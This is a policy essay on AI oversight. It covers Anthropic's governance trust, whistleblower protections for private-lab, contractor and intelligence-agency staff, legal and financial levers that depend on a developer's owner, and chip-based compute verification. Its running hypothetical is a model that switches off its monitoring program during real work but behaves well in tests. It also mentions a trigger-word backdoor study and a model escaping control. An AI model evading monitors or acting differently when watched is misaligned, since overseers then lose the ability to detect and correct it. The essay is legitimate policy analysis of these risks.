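Anthropic's founders built their safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, before they needed very large sums. The trust has the power to elect most of the board, but it didn't choose its first director until 2024, and its appointees became a majority only in April 2026. Critics on the forum LessWrong pointed out in 2024 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. If that is still true after the stock-market listing, such a majority would need the founders' votes.

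There is no public sign that the trust has ever overruled the founders. In February 2026, two months before the trust's appointees became a majority of the board, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. The company's rules required the board to consult the trust about such changes, and no trustee objected in public. That autumn, Anthropic warned in a stock-market filing, quoted in Zvi's *AI #193*, that it "may imminently meet" its own safety policy's definition of dramatically faster progress caused by AI. If it does, directors chosen by the trust will face the harder decision of whether a company that has promised so much to its computing suppliers can afford to slow down.

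## Reporting AI dangers from inside classified work

An engineer who sees a model misbehave may want to warn people outside her team. Her legal protection depends on who employs her and whether she works with secrets. Suppose she finds that a new model switched off the program monitoring it 20 times in 1,000 ordinary work sessions but never in 1,000 safety tests. If the model behaved the same way in both settings, the chance that all 20 cases would fall in the ordinary sessions is about one in a million. She concludes that the model recognises tests and behaves well only during them. Her managers reply that the tests involved different tasks, and go ahead with the launch.

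The case is hypothetical but plausible, since Betley and colleagues trained a model that misbehaved almost only when a trigger word appeared. The managers might also be right, because her numbers show a difference but not its cause. She needs to reach someone with the skill to investigate and the power to act. Her options depend greatly on whether she works at a private lab in California, a contractor doing classified work for the Pentagon, or an intelligence agency such as the NSA.

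### A private lab in California

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the main American law written for her situation. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the text in a database of AI laws, includes a whistleblower chapter that protects staff who report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the lab has broken no law. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping its operators' control.

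The engineer may tell her managers, a colleague with authority to investigate, the state's attorney general or a federal authority. If the lab punishes her and she shows that her report contributed to the punishment, the lab must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have punished her anyway. She can also ask a judge to block the punishment while the case continues.

A lab with annual revenue above $500 million must also give employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers. It must send monthly updates to anyone who files a report and tell its directors about the reports every quarter. A lab that has no sales and is funded by people committed to its mission, such as Safe Superintelligence, has none of these duties, however powerful its models are.

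SB 53 protects employees who report a danger only if they are responsible for dealing with the risk of "critical safety incidents". The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* warned that a court might read this to include anyone who works on information security, or only a few members of the safety team. An engineer who ran the safety tests would probably qualify, but one who noticed a danger while fixing a product might not. The institute also pointed out that a risk of 49 deaths would fall below the threshold, whereas New York protects people who report a serious danger to one person.

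The engineer is safer if she can find a breach of the law, because any employee may report one. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Her 20 cases happened in ordinary work, so they might qualify. If they do, the lab must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the lab has also published a system card claiming that the model accepts monitoring, she could report that claim as misleading. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to report the incident or for making the misleading claim.

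It is less clear what would happen to the model. The Institute for Law & AI found that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless the lab has broken a law, and that the emergency office cannot force a company to change its behaviour. The penalty for punishing a whistleblower is at most $10,000, about what Anthropic earned every five seconds in the third quarter of 2026. A lawsuit from the engineer would be a stronger deterrent. Contractors generally cannot use SB 53, though labs often hire them to test models.

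### Agreements that buy silence

Until recently, some labs could discourage former staff from speaking. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo gave up a claim to nearly $2 million of OpenAI shares rather than sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). In an open letter that June, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns.

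SB 53 now bars developers from making or enforcing contracts that stop covered staff from reporting to the authorities. A 2016 federal law lets people reveal trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected legal violation. Neither law protects an engineer who gives confidential test results to a journalist.

Staff at a publicly traded company can also report to the US stock-market regulator, which forbids contracts that prevent such reports and sometimes pays rewards. An Anthropic employee, for example, could report that the company had misled its shareholders about a known danger. A state laboratory would have no shareholders to mislead, so its staff would lose this protection.

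### The pending federal bill

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 with senators from both parties. The bill would protect employees and contractors who report a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI. The danger would not have to meet a minimum number of deaths. They could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency or any member of Congress. A worker who won her case would get her job back and double her lost pay, and no contract could waive these rights.

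Congress had not passed the whistleblower bill by the start of December 2026. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the whistleblower bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described it as still pending on 5 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that negotiators were still working on the defence bill on 1 December. If they leave the amendment out and the Senate does not act by early January, the sponsors will have to start again in the new Congress.

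California's own law could also change. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that a House package would move the state's frontier safety rules to the federal level.

### How AI staff have dissented in public

Employees have spoken out even without much legal protection. Leopold Aschenbrenner said that OpenAI fired him in April 2024 partly because he had sent its board a memo about weak security. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues recount that in January 2026 the company fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. It accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Because outsiders can't tell who is right in either case, it matters a lot who bears the burden of proof.

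Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, partly because, he said, AI developers sincerely thought the technology might wipe out humanity this decade. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that his departure increased public alarm while senators were negotiating a safety bill. President Trump called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Other employees signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter.

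Coxon explained himself on X without asking the government's permission. He revealed no technical secrets and did not need to, because the public already knew roughly what Anthropic was building. Someone inside a programme that nobody had heard of would find it much harder to give a warning in general terms.

### A contractor with a clearance

If the engineer's company is building a classified model for the Pentagon, SB 53 may offer less protection. The law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and it does not count lawful federal activity as a catastrophic risk. As the government buys more of a lab's work, California's protection is likely to cover less of it. Two employees of the same lab could have different rights after finding the same fault, one in the public model and the other in the version on a classified network.

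A federal law on defence contractors gives her some protection. She can report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" to the Pentagon officials who oversee the contract, an inspector general (an official who investigates wrongdoing inside an agency), the Government Accountability Office or Congress. She can give classified details only to people cleared to receive them. If the company punishes her, the Pentagon's inspector general investigates and the department can order the company to reinstate her. If the department refuses, she can sue the company and have a jury decide the case.

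That law excludes contractors who work for the intelligence agencies. Congress passed separate protections for them in early 2018 (DeVine, *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections*, 2019), but these contractors cannot sue over a reprisal in the same way.

Grassley's bill might add little protection for people doing classified work. It protects only a "lawful act" of disclosure and does not mention classified information. An engineer who gave secret test results to a member of Congress over an ordinary phone line would probably not be protected.

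### An intelligence employee

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers most federal staff but leaves out the intelligence agencies. An engineer at the NSA would have to rely on separate rules, beginning with the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998.

Under the 1998 act, she can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general. Until Congress revised the procedure in December 2024, the inspector general had 14 days to judge whether a complaint was credible, and the agency head then had seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. Complaints must now be in writing, according to Counsel Stack's *Additional provisions with respect to Inspectors General of the intelligence community*. If the inspector general does not support her, she can approach the committees herself, but she must first tell the agency head and follow instructions on how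 to contact the committees securely. No court can review what officials decide at these steps, according to a summary by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

Despite its name, the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 did not protect anyone from punishment. President Obama tried to fill that gap in 2012 with Presidential Policy Directive 19, which forbids reprisals, including the withdrawal of a security clearance, against intelligence staff for reporting through approved channels. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Making Lawful Disclosures* explains that the agency's own inspector general reviews an alleged reprisal first, and that the employee can then ask the inspector general for the whole intelligence community for an outside review. The outside reviewers can recommend a remedy, but the head of the employee's agency decides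 whether to provide it.

Congress put much of PPD-19 into law in 2014. The main statute, 50 U.S.C. § 3234, covers the NSA, the CIA and several other agencies but excludes the FBI, which has its own rules. It leaves enforcement to the president.

In 2018 the Daily Beast reported on an unfinished official review of 190 reprisal complaints at six intelligence agencies. The agencies had ruled for the whistleblower in only one case, which took 742 days. Some of the other complaints may have been weak, but such a low rate would not encourage the engineer to report.

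| | Private lab in California | Contractor on classified Pentagon work | Intelligence employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom she may tell | Managers, the attorney general, a federal authority | Managers, Pentagon contract officials, inspectors general, Congress | Managers, the agency head, inspectors general, the intelligence committees |
| Who rules on a reprisal | A court | The Pentagon, then a court | The agency head, on inspectors general's advice |
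| Risk if she tells a journalist | Dismissal or a lawsuit | Prison, if the information is classified | Prison, if the information is classified |

### Does a dangerous model count as a legal wrong?

Whistleblower law developed around fraud, waste and lawbreaking, and building a model that behaves differently during tests may be legal. Some rules for cleared staff also cover dangers. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections* (2019) lists a "substantial danger to public health and safety" among the things intelligence whistleblowers may report.

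Courts have accepted warnings about dangers even when no law was broken. In 2004 the Interior Department fired Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, after she told the Washington Post that short staffing endangered the public. In 2010 a federal appeals court ruled in her favour after considering how likely, how soon and how serious the harm might be. She got her job back the next year. Her information was not classified, so the law protected her even though she had gone to a newspaper.

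A general warning that the model might one day escape would probably fail the first two parts of that test, because nobody can say how likely an escape is or when it might happen. The engineer could give a more specific warning. If the agency planned to run 500 sessions a day, she could predict from her records that the model would switch off its monitor in about ten of them. That harm is likely and would start immediately, though she would still have to explain why a model without a monitor was dangerous.

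The definition of "urgent concern" includes a "serious or flagrant problem" or "deficiency" in an intelligence activity, even if no one has broken the law. It excludes differences of opinion about public policy. Her managers could describe the dispute as a difference of opinion among experts, and an inspector general without technical staff might leave it alone for that reason. A false statement to Congress is also an urgent concern, so she would have a stronger complaint if the managers had told a committee that the model passed its tests and left out the other records.

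The reported activity must also be an intelligence activity, so a model that helps the Army find targets may not qualify. Officials used this limit in 2019, after an intelligence employee complained about President Trump's telephone call with the president of Ukraine. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, but the Justice Department concluded that the call was not an intelligence activity, so the acting director of national intelligence withheld the complaint from Congress. Congress learned of it because the inspector general told the intelligence committees that it existed. In 2022 Congress gave inspectors general the sole authority within the executive branch to decide which complaints are urgent.

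### Losing a clearance

Managers who want to silence a cleared engineer can report doubts about her reliability to the security office instead of dismissing her. If she loses her clearance, she can no longer do her job.

The Supreme Court made security clearance decisions very hard to challenge in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan was a labourer at a submarine base in Washington State. The Navy refused him a clearance because of his criminal record and past drinking, then dismissed him because the job required one. By five votes to three, the court ruled that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could check whether the Navy had followed its procedures, but not whether it was right to refuse the clearance. The justices reasoned that no one has a right to a clearance, and that predicting who might betray a secret is a job for the executive branch. They added that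 Congress could provide otherwise.

Later courts applied the ruling to whistleblowers, though Egan was not one. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the same board could not consider a claim that officials had suspended a clearance to punish a whistleblower, because it would have to judge the reasons for the suspension. The engineer would have to rely on PPD-19 and the related laws, which leave the final decision to the government that took her clearance away.

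Courts sometimes intervene when a clearance is withdrawn for obviously political reasons. In December 2025 a federal judge ordered the government not to enforce Trump's withdrawal of a clearance from Mark Zaid, a lawyer who had represented the 2019 whistleblower. Trump had announced the decision in public, with a list of his opponents. An engineer whose file records only a vague concern about her judgement would have much less evidence of motive to show a judge.

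### Going public, and what happened to Thomas Drake

The Espionage Act of 1917 makes it a crime to deliberately give national defence information to someone not entitled to it, with up to ten years in prison for each offence. Courts have not let defendants argue that the disclosure benefited the public, so an engineer who revealed classified evidence that a model was dangerous could go to prison even if the evidence was correct.

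She would not be free to write about it after resigning either. Intelligence staff agree to let their agency check for secrets in anything they write about their work before they publish it, and the duty lasts for life. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without this review. The government did not claim in court that the book contained classified information, but in 1980 the Supreme Court made him hand over all his earnings from it. A former NSA engineer who wanted to post a resignation statement like Coxon's would first have to submit it to the agency she was criticising.

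Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, used the approved channels first. He thought that Trailblazer, an expensive project to sift intercepted communications, was wasting money, and that the agency was illegally spying on Americans. He told his superiors, the NSA's inspector general and congressional staff, and was a witness for a 2002 complaint to the Pentagon's inspector general. The resulting 2004 report supported many of the criticisms. The NSA abandoned Trailblazer in 2006.

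Drake had also contacted a Baltimore Sun reporter and, by his account, gave her only unclassified information. The FBI searched his home in 2007. In 2010 prosecutors charged him with ten felonies, five of them under the Espionage Act, and he faced up to 35 years in prison. The case collapsed in June 2011, days before the trial, and Drake pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, exceeding authorised use of a computer. He received a year's probation and 240 hours of community service. By then he had lost his career and was working in an Apple shop. The judge criticised the government for making him wait so long.

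Prosecutors pursued Drake over his contact with the press, so the case does not prove that the approved channels are dangerous. But John Crane, a former senior official in the Pentagon inspector general's office, alleged in 2016 that his colleagues had helped investigators identify the people behind the complaint. The case also predates PPD-19, but that directive protects only approved disclosures, so officials could still prosecute someone in Drake's position today.

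### How independent are inspectors general?

Inspectors general work inside the agencies they investigate, and the president can remove them. In April 2020 Trump dismissed Michael Atkinson, who had told Congress about the Ukraine complaint. In January 2025 he dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons the law requires. That September a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but declined to reinstate anyone.

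Even a sympathetic inspector general may not get a complaint to Congress quickly. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that a complaint against Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, had been held up in her office for about eight months. Her office called the complaint baseless.

Her successor, Jay Clayton, also chairs the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump told to keep America ahead in AI. If the engineer complained to the inspector general for the whole intelligence community, the complaint would usually go through Clayton to reach Congress. He might forward it promptly, especially since he has told companies to report their own incidents without delay, but it would be evidence against a programme that his task force wants to succeed.

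The committees could question officials in secret and cut the programme's budget, but they could not easily tell the public what they learned. Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate intelligence committee, warned in 2011 that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government interpreted its surveillance powers, but secrecy rules kept him from explaining what he meant. The public found out in 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave documents to journalists.

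### The case for secrecy

A government has good reasons to stop the engineer from publishing her findings. If the model guarded a military network, a hostile intelligence service could use them to make the model behave as it does when unobserved, and then exploit that behaviour. Rivals could also use the findings to check their own models for the same flaw without doing the research themselves.

The engineer may also be mistaken. In a compartmentalised programme, she might not know that another team had already found the fault and would fix it before anyone used the model. If every employee could decide which secrets the public needed, the least careful one would determine what became public. Klaus Fuchs also believed he was right to pass the atomic bomb's design to the Soviet Union. Snowden exposed a phone-records programme that an appeals court later ruled illegal, but he also took many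 documents about foreign spying that had nothing to do with it.

Approved channels could serve a cleared employee better than the press. An inspector general with the right clearance can demand the model, the records and the managers' emails, whereas a journalist would have only the employee's account. Classification rules also forbid officials from classifying information merely to hide a mistake or avoid embarrassment, and let cleared staff challenge a classification they think improper.

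This argument justifies keeping the details secret only if someone competent receives them. The scientists who objected inside the Manhattan Project had to take their objections to the men in charge of it, and an inspector general's office staffed mostly by lawyers and auditors would not be much better placed to judge an AI model.

### Cleared technical reviewers

One remedy is to give inspectors general and the intelligence committees a standing group of AI specialists with security clearances. There are partial precedents. Since 2015, the secret court that approves intelligence surveillance has been able to seek independent advice from cleared outsiders, including technical experts. JASON, a group of mostly university scientists, has advised the Pentagon on classified problems since 1960. The *Right to Warn* letter proposed something similar for private labs, an anonymous way to take concerns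 to an independent body with the relevant expertise.

Such a group could settle much of the engineer's dispute with an experiment. Reviewers would take the tasks from her ordinary sessions and add the signs that might give away a test, such as obviously fake names. They would also take the original test tasks and remove those signs, then run all four combinations:

| | Looks like a test | Looks like real work |
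|---|---|---|
| Tasks from the safety tests | Original safety tests | New |
| Tasks from ordinary sessions | New | Original ordinary sessions |

The engineer would be right if the model switched off its monitor whenever the session looked like real work, whatever the task, and her managers would be right if it did so only on the ordinary tasks, however they looked. A mixed result would mean both explanations mattered. Because the reviewers could miss signs that the model had noticed it was being tested, a reassuring result would be weaker evidence than an alarming one.

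The reviewers would still need the power to compel action, or at least to report directly to Congress. Some would have to come from outside the programme, and all would need protection from dismissal. In January 2025 Trump removed three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which has access to secret counter-terrorism programmes, leaving the board with too few members to conduct its normal business.

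Congress could also state that a serious risk of losing control of an AI system is an urgent concern, even if no one has broken a law and the system does not belong to an intelligence agency. *Strengthening Protections for Intelligence Community Whistleblowers*, from POGO, a group that investigates government misconduct, recommends forbidding officials to reveal a whistleblower's identity without consent and letting whistleblowers sue if officials do so. *Egan* would not necessarily prevent reform, since the justices left room for Congress to let courts review clearance decisions. A law could, for example, let a judge examine the motive for withdrawing a clearance without deciding whether the engineer should have one, and order the agency to reconsider if it had acted to punish her.

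## Which laws and pressures still apply when the owner changes

A warning from inside a lab helps only if somebody outside has power over the developer, and that power depends largely on who owns the developer. Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 chips in a data centre near Chicago. Each chip does about 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, so a run of 10²⁷ calculations takes about 116 days. In the third month the model starts switching off the program that monitors it.

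The training run could belong to a publicly traded company (such as Google's parent, Alphabet), a founder's private company with no sales (such as Safe Superintelligence), a contractor building the model only for the Pentagon, or the federal government's own laboratory.

| Safety lever | Listed company | Founder's company | Defence contractor | Federal laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, if it sells in Europe | Not before release | No | No |
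| State AI laws | Yes | Some duties, but no fines | Yes, except for secrets | No |
| Lawsuits by victims | Yes | Yes | Often blocked | Mostly blocked |
| Securities law | Full disclosure | Ban on fraud only | Depends on whether it is listed | No |
| Lenders and insurers | Yes | Only if it needs them | Weak | No |
| Congress's budget | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Official orders | Mainly over sales | Mainly over sales | Through the contract | Direct |
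| Public auditors | Only on federal contracts | No | On the contract | Yes, with exceptions |
| Control of chips | Yes | Yes | Yes, but with priority | The government controls its own supply |
| Treaties | Through national law | Through national law | Through national law | Directly |

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a hundredth of the imagined run. A company that offers such a model in the EU must test it, reduce its risks, protect its weights and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw the model. The listed company would have to comply if it had European customers, even though it trained the model near Chicago. The founder's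 company probably would not have to, because the act's preamble excludes models that a developer uses only internally.

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever type of organisation is involved. A private contractor therefore gets the same exemption as an army. A public body that offered Europeans a civilian model would have to comply, because the act's definition of a provider includes public authorities.

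The word "exclusively" matters for a general-purpose model sold to both offices and armies, because the preamble makes clear that a product with both civilian and military purposes stays within the act. The Commission could therefore examine the general model. But the company could fine-tune a copy to refuse less and build an exempt, purely military system on it. If another firm did the fine-tuning, the Commission's 2025 guidelines would normally make that firm responsible for a new model only if it used more than a third of the original computing power, about 3.3 × 10²⁶ calculations for this model. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so the Commission could end up checking the original model while only the military checked the copy.

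The exemption also mentions AI systems but not general-purpose models, which the act regulates separately. A lawyer could argue that the act still covers a model sold only to a European defence ministry. The Commission would probably not pursue this argument, because the same article protects the member states' powers over national security.

### Three state laws

Congress has not passed an equivalent law, so the main American rules come from California, New York and Illinois. When he signed the Illinois law in 2026, Governor JB Pritzker said Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation, according to Capitol News Illinois. All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations.

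| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| Largest fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |
| Binds a public body? | Unclear from the text | No | No |
| Binds a contractor? | Yes, unless a federal contract strictly conflicts | Yes | Yes |

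The Illinois fines come from an earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concluded that the three states' laws cover any developer whose models people in those states can use, and cited a projection that over 200 models will exceed the threshold by 2030.

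The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies to any "person" who trains a frontier model, and defines a person as an individual, a company or another "nongovernmental" group. The Illinois law has almost the same definition, so a federal laboratory is not a developer under either law. New York also exempted Empire AI, a research computing consortium that the state supports, and academic research at universities in the state. The copy of SB 53 in AGORA does not define "person".

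It is unclear how the definitions apply to most of the US Department of Energy's national laboratories, because private organisations run them. A company owned by the University of Chicago, for example, runs Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, and it would seem to be a nongovernmental developer if Argonne did the imagined run. Federal constitutional law would probably still protect it from direct state regulation. In *Goodyear Atomic Corp. v. Miller* (1988), the Supreme Court explained that states cannot directly regulate a federally owned facility doing federal work, even one run by a contractor, unless Congress clearly allows it. California's failure to define "person" therefore makes little difference to a federal laboratory.

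A contractor that trained the model in its own building would have much less protection from state law. States can usually apply general laws to federal contractors, though they cannot single them out. In 2022 the Supreme Court struck down a Washington State law that made it easier for workers at one federal nuclear site to claim compensation. The AI laws avoid that problem because they apply to all large developers.

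Many of the duties in these laws apply only to developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. These developers must publish a safety framework and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. Smaller developers must still report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but only large developers face fines for breaking these rules.

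This threshold affects the two private owners differently. Money from investors or a founder's own fortune is not revenue, so the founder's company could spend billions without crossing it. But revenue from affiliates, meaning businesses under common control, does count, so the company would cross the threshold if its founder also controlled a profitable rocket company. The Pentagon's payments to the contractor count as revenue, so a $600 million contract would make it a large developer even if it had no other customers.

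The model's switching off of its monitor could count as a critical safety incident under all three laws if it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The listed company and the founder's company would then have to report it. The contractor could avoid reporting it under these laws, because none of them counts risk from the federal government's lawful activity as catastrophic risk. The Pentagon's own rules require a contractor to report a cyber incident on its network within 72 hours, but disabling a monitor without letting anyone in might not count as one.

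Only Illinois requires an independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). New York dropped a similar requirement from its final law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make the fee depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. The White House Accord does not require companies to publish their auditors' findings.

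That audit would be difficult for the contractor. An auditor needs a federal clearance to read classified files, so the government that wanted the model would also decide who could audit it. The developer may remove national security information from its published report and must explain the removals only as far as secrecy allows, so a report on a classified model could be nearly blank and still comply.

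All three laws let developers meet some or all of their duties by following equivalent federal rules. Illinois would accept only federal rules that included independent audits. Congress could also override the state laws altogether, which would end their requirements for all developers, whoever owns them.

### What a victim could claim

If the model escaped and patients died because it shut down a hospital's computers, their families could sue the listed company or the founder's company for negligence, because the state AI laws leave other legal claims intact. The families would have to prove that the company had been careless and that its model caused the deaths.

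The federal government is immune from lawsuits unless it consents. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 allows suits over many kinds of negligence by federal staff, but not over choices that involve policy judgement. It also excludes claims over harm suffered abroad or wartime combat activities, and it bars punitive damages.

Those exceptions blocked claims by people who lived downwind of the Nevada nuclear tests. In 1984 a federal judge in Utah ruled that the government had negligently failed to warn and protect them, and found in favour of ten of the 24 victims in the cases he tried. An appeals court reversed the decision in 1987, holding that choices about safety during the tests were matters of policy. In 1990 Congress created a fund that paid $50,000 to downwind residents who had developed certain cancers. The families of the hospital patients might also have to depend on Congress, because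 officials would describe the decision to continue the training run as a policy choice.

A contractor can share in this protection. In 1983 David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, survived a crash off Virginia but drowned because he could not get out. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch should not have opened outwards against the pressure of the water. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if three conditions hold:

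- the government approved reasonably precise specifications
- the equipment conformed to them
- the contractor warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not

These conditions were written for hardware and are hard to apply to a trained model. If the Pentagon specified "minimal refusal rates" and the model then helped a soldier commit a crime, the contractor would have a good defence. The defence would be weaker if the model switched off its monitor, because nobody specified that. The contractor might argue that the Pentagon had approved its training method in detail, and a court would have to decide whether that counts as approving a design. The third condition helps safety because a contractor that hides a danger loses the defence.

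A lawsuit can end before a court decides any of this, because the state secrets privilege lets the government withhold evidence that would endanger national security. The Supreme Court recognised the privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), after the widows of three civilian engineers killed in an Air Force plane crash asked for the accident report. Without reading the report, the judges accepted that it might reveal secret equipment. When it became public decades later, it described poor maintenance and contained little about the equipment.

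The government can also use the state secrets privilege in a lawsuit against a private company. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed a case on that basis, brought by five men who said a Boeing subsidiary had helped the CIA fly them to countries where interrogators tortured them. The listed company would therefore be harder to sue over a classified version of its model than over the public one.

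### Investors, lenders and insurers

A listed company must publish its finances and main risks, and disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. The US attorney general can delay that notice for national security reasons. The head of a security agency, acting with the president's authority, can excuse a company from ordinary bookkeeping rules for secret work. A founder's private company may not defraud its investors, but it does not have to report to the public. If one person supplied all the money, even the ban on defrauding investors would have little effect.

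Lenders have some influence over a company that borrows to buy chips, because they can set conditions on the loan. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argued in *Sovereign by necessity?* that most commercial frontier labs have more debt relative to income than almost any other industry would tolerate. But a bank, like a shareholder, can lose only the money it put in, and it may want a model release to go ahead so that the borrower can pay its interest.

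Insurers have a better record of improving safety. In the nineteenth century, American insurers inspected steam boilers before covering them. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that several large insurers, including AIG, had asked regulators for permission to exclude claims involving AI. With such exclusions, insurers would not pay for an AI accident and so would have no reason to inspect.

The state can cover losses in place of an insurer without taking over the insurer's inspections. Under a 1958 law, the Pentagon can promise to cover a contractor's losses from unusually hazardous work. This would help victims' families get compensated but give the contractor less reason to prevent the accident. The federal government usually covers its own losses, so a federal laboratory would have neither a lender nor an insurer.

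Congress could instead threaten the laboratory's budget, a stronger threat than any private insurer could make. It can forbid spending on a particular model or make funding depend on a safety test. Secrecy can weaken this power too. In 2003 Congress stopped funding Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to search huge collections of personal data for signs of terrorism. In 2006 the National Journal reported that parts of the project had continued with money from the classified budget.

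### Levers that only a state has

A president could order the federal laboratory to stop the imagined run that afternoon, or to restart a run that engineers had halted. Officials have less direct power over a company, though the export restrictions of June 2026 show that they can disrupt its sales. Anthropic switched off two models for everyone because, as Woodward and Rogoyski explained, it could not quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning, but the restrictions did not stop Anthropic from training models.

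Auditors at the GAO can demand records from federal agencies, and usually from contractors about their contracts, as they did when they reviewed the Pentagon's AI projects. Their powers are weaker over work that the president has designated as foreign intelligence. Inspectors general can investigate their own agencies, but the defence secretary may stop a Pentagon investigation that touches on secret operations or intelligence, and must tell Congress when doing so. Under the Freedom of Information Act, people can also request unclassified documents from a federal laboratory, but not from a private lab.

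**Chips.** A government can restrict chip exports or move its own orders to the front of the queue. These controls are stronger than similar controls on software because few companies make the most advanced chips. Data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), so rules about them would affect very few other buyers.

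**Treaties.** Only governments can sign treaties that limit AI, and a treaty is worth little if nobody can check compliance. The 1972 convention banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles required inspections, and by 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

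### Checking military computing with the chips themselves

Limits on AI models are harder to verify than limits on missiles, because a data centre looks the same whether it is running a permitted model or a forbidden one. O'Gara and colleagues, drawing on a 2024 workshop of specialists in hardware security, AI and policy, describe ways to build checks into the chips.

Each chip would count its calculations on a protected meter that can only go up, then sign the total with a secret key that its owner could not copy. Inspectors would add up the 100,000 totals and find about 10²⁷ calculations, without seeing the model or its data. They would also need to know which chips had worked together, since a developer could disguise one large run as many small ones. Encrypted links between chips could record this, or limit how many chips can connect.

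Inspectors could also check roughly where a chip was. Their server would send it a question that only that chip could answer, and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a ten-millisecond round trip would mean the chip was at most 1,500 kilometres away. The owner could make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but could not make it seem closer.

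The strictest version is a licence built into the chip. The run needs 10²² calculations from each chip. If a licence allowed 10²¹, each chip would stop after about twelve days until it received a new one, and the run would need ten licences. Two governments could agree that both had to sign each licence, so either could halt a run after an incident like the one with the monitor by refusing to sign the next licence.

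Reliable evidence of compliance could make military restraint more credible. O'Gara and colleagues argue that rivals race partly because each suspects the other of breaking the rules, and that such evidence would reduce the pressure to race. It could also expose fewer secrets than a human inspection, since an inspector might see much more than the agreed totals.

Governments still have strong reasons to refuse. A list of where military chips are and how heavily they are used would show an enemy which data centres to attack and when. If the chips needed a licence that another country could withhold, that country could disable part of an army's equipment in a crisis, and few defence ministers would accept that. A rival government might also suspect that the chips had hidden functions. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in its H20 chips, after American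 legislators proposed tracking where exported chips went. Nvidia denied that the chips had any.

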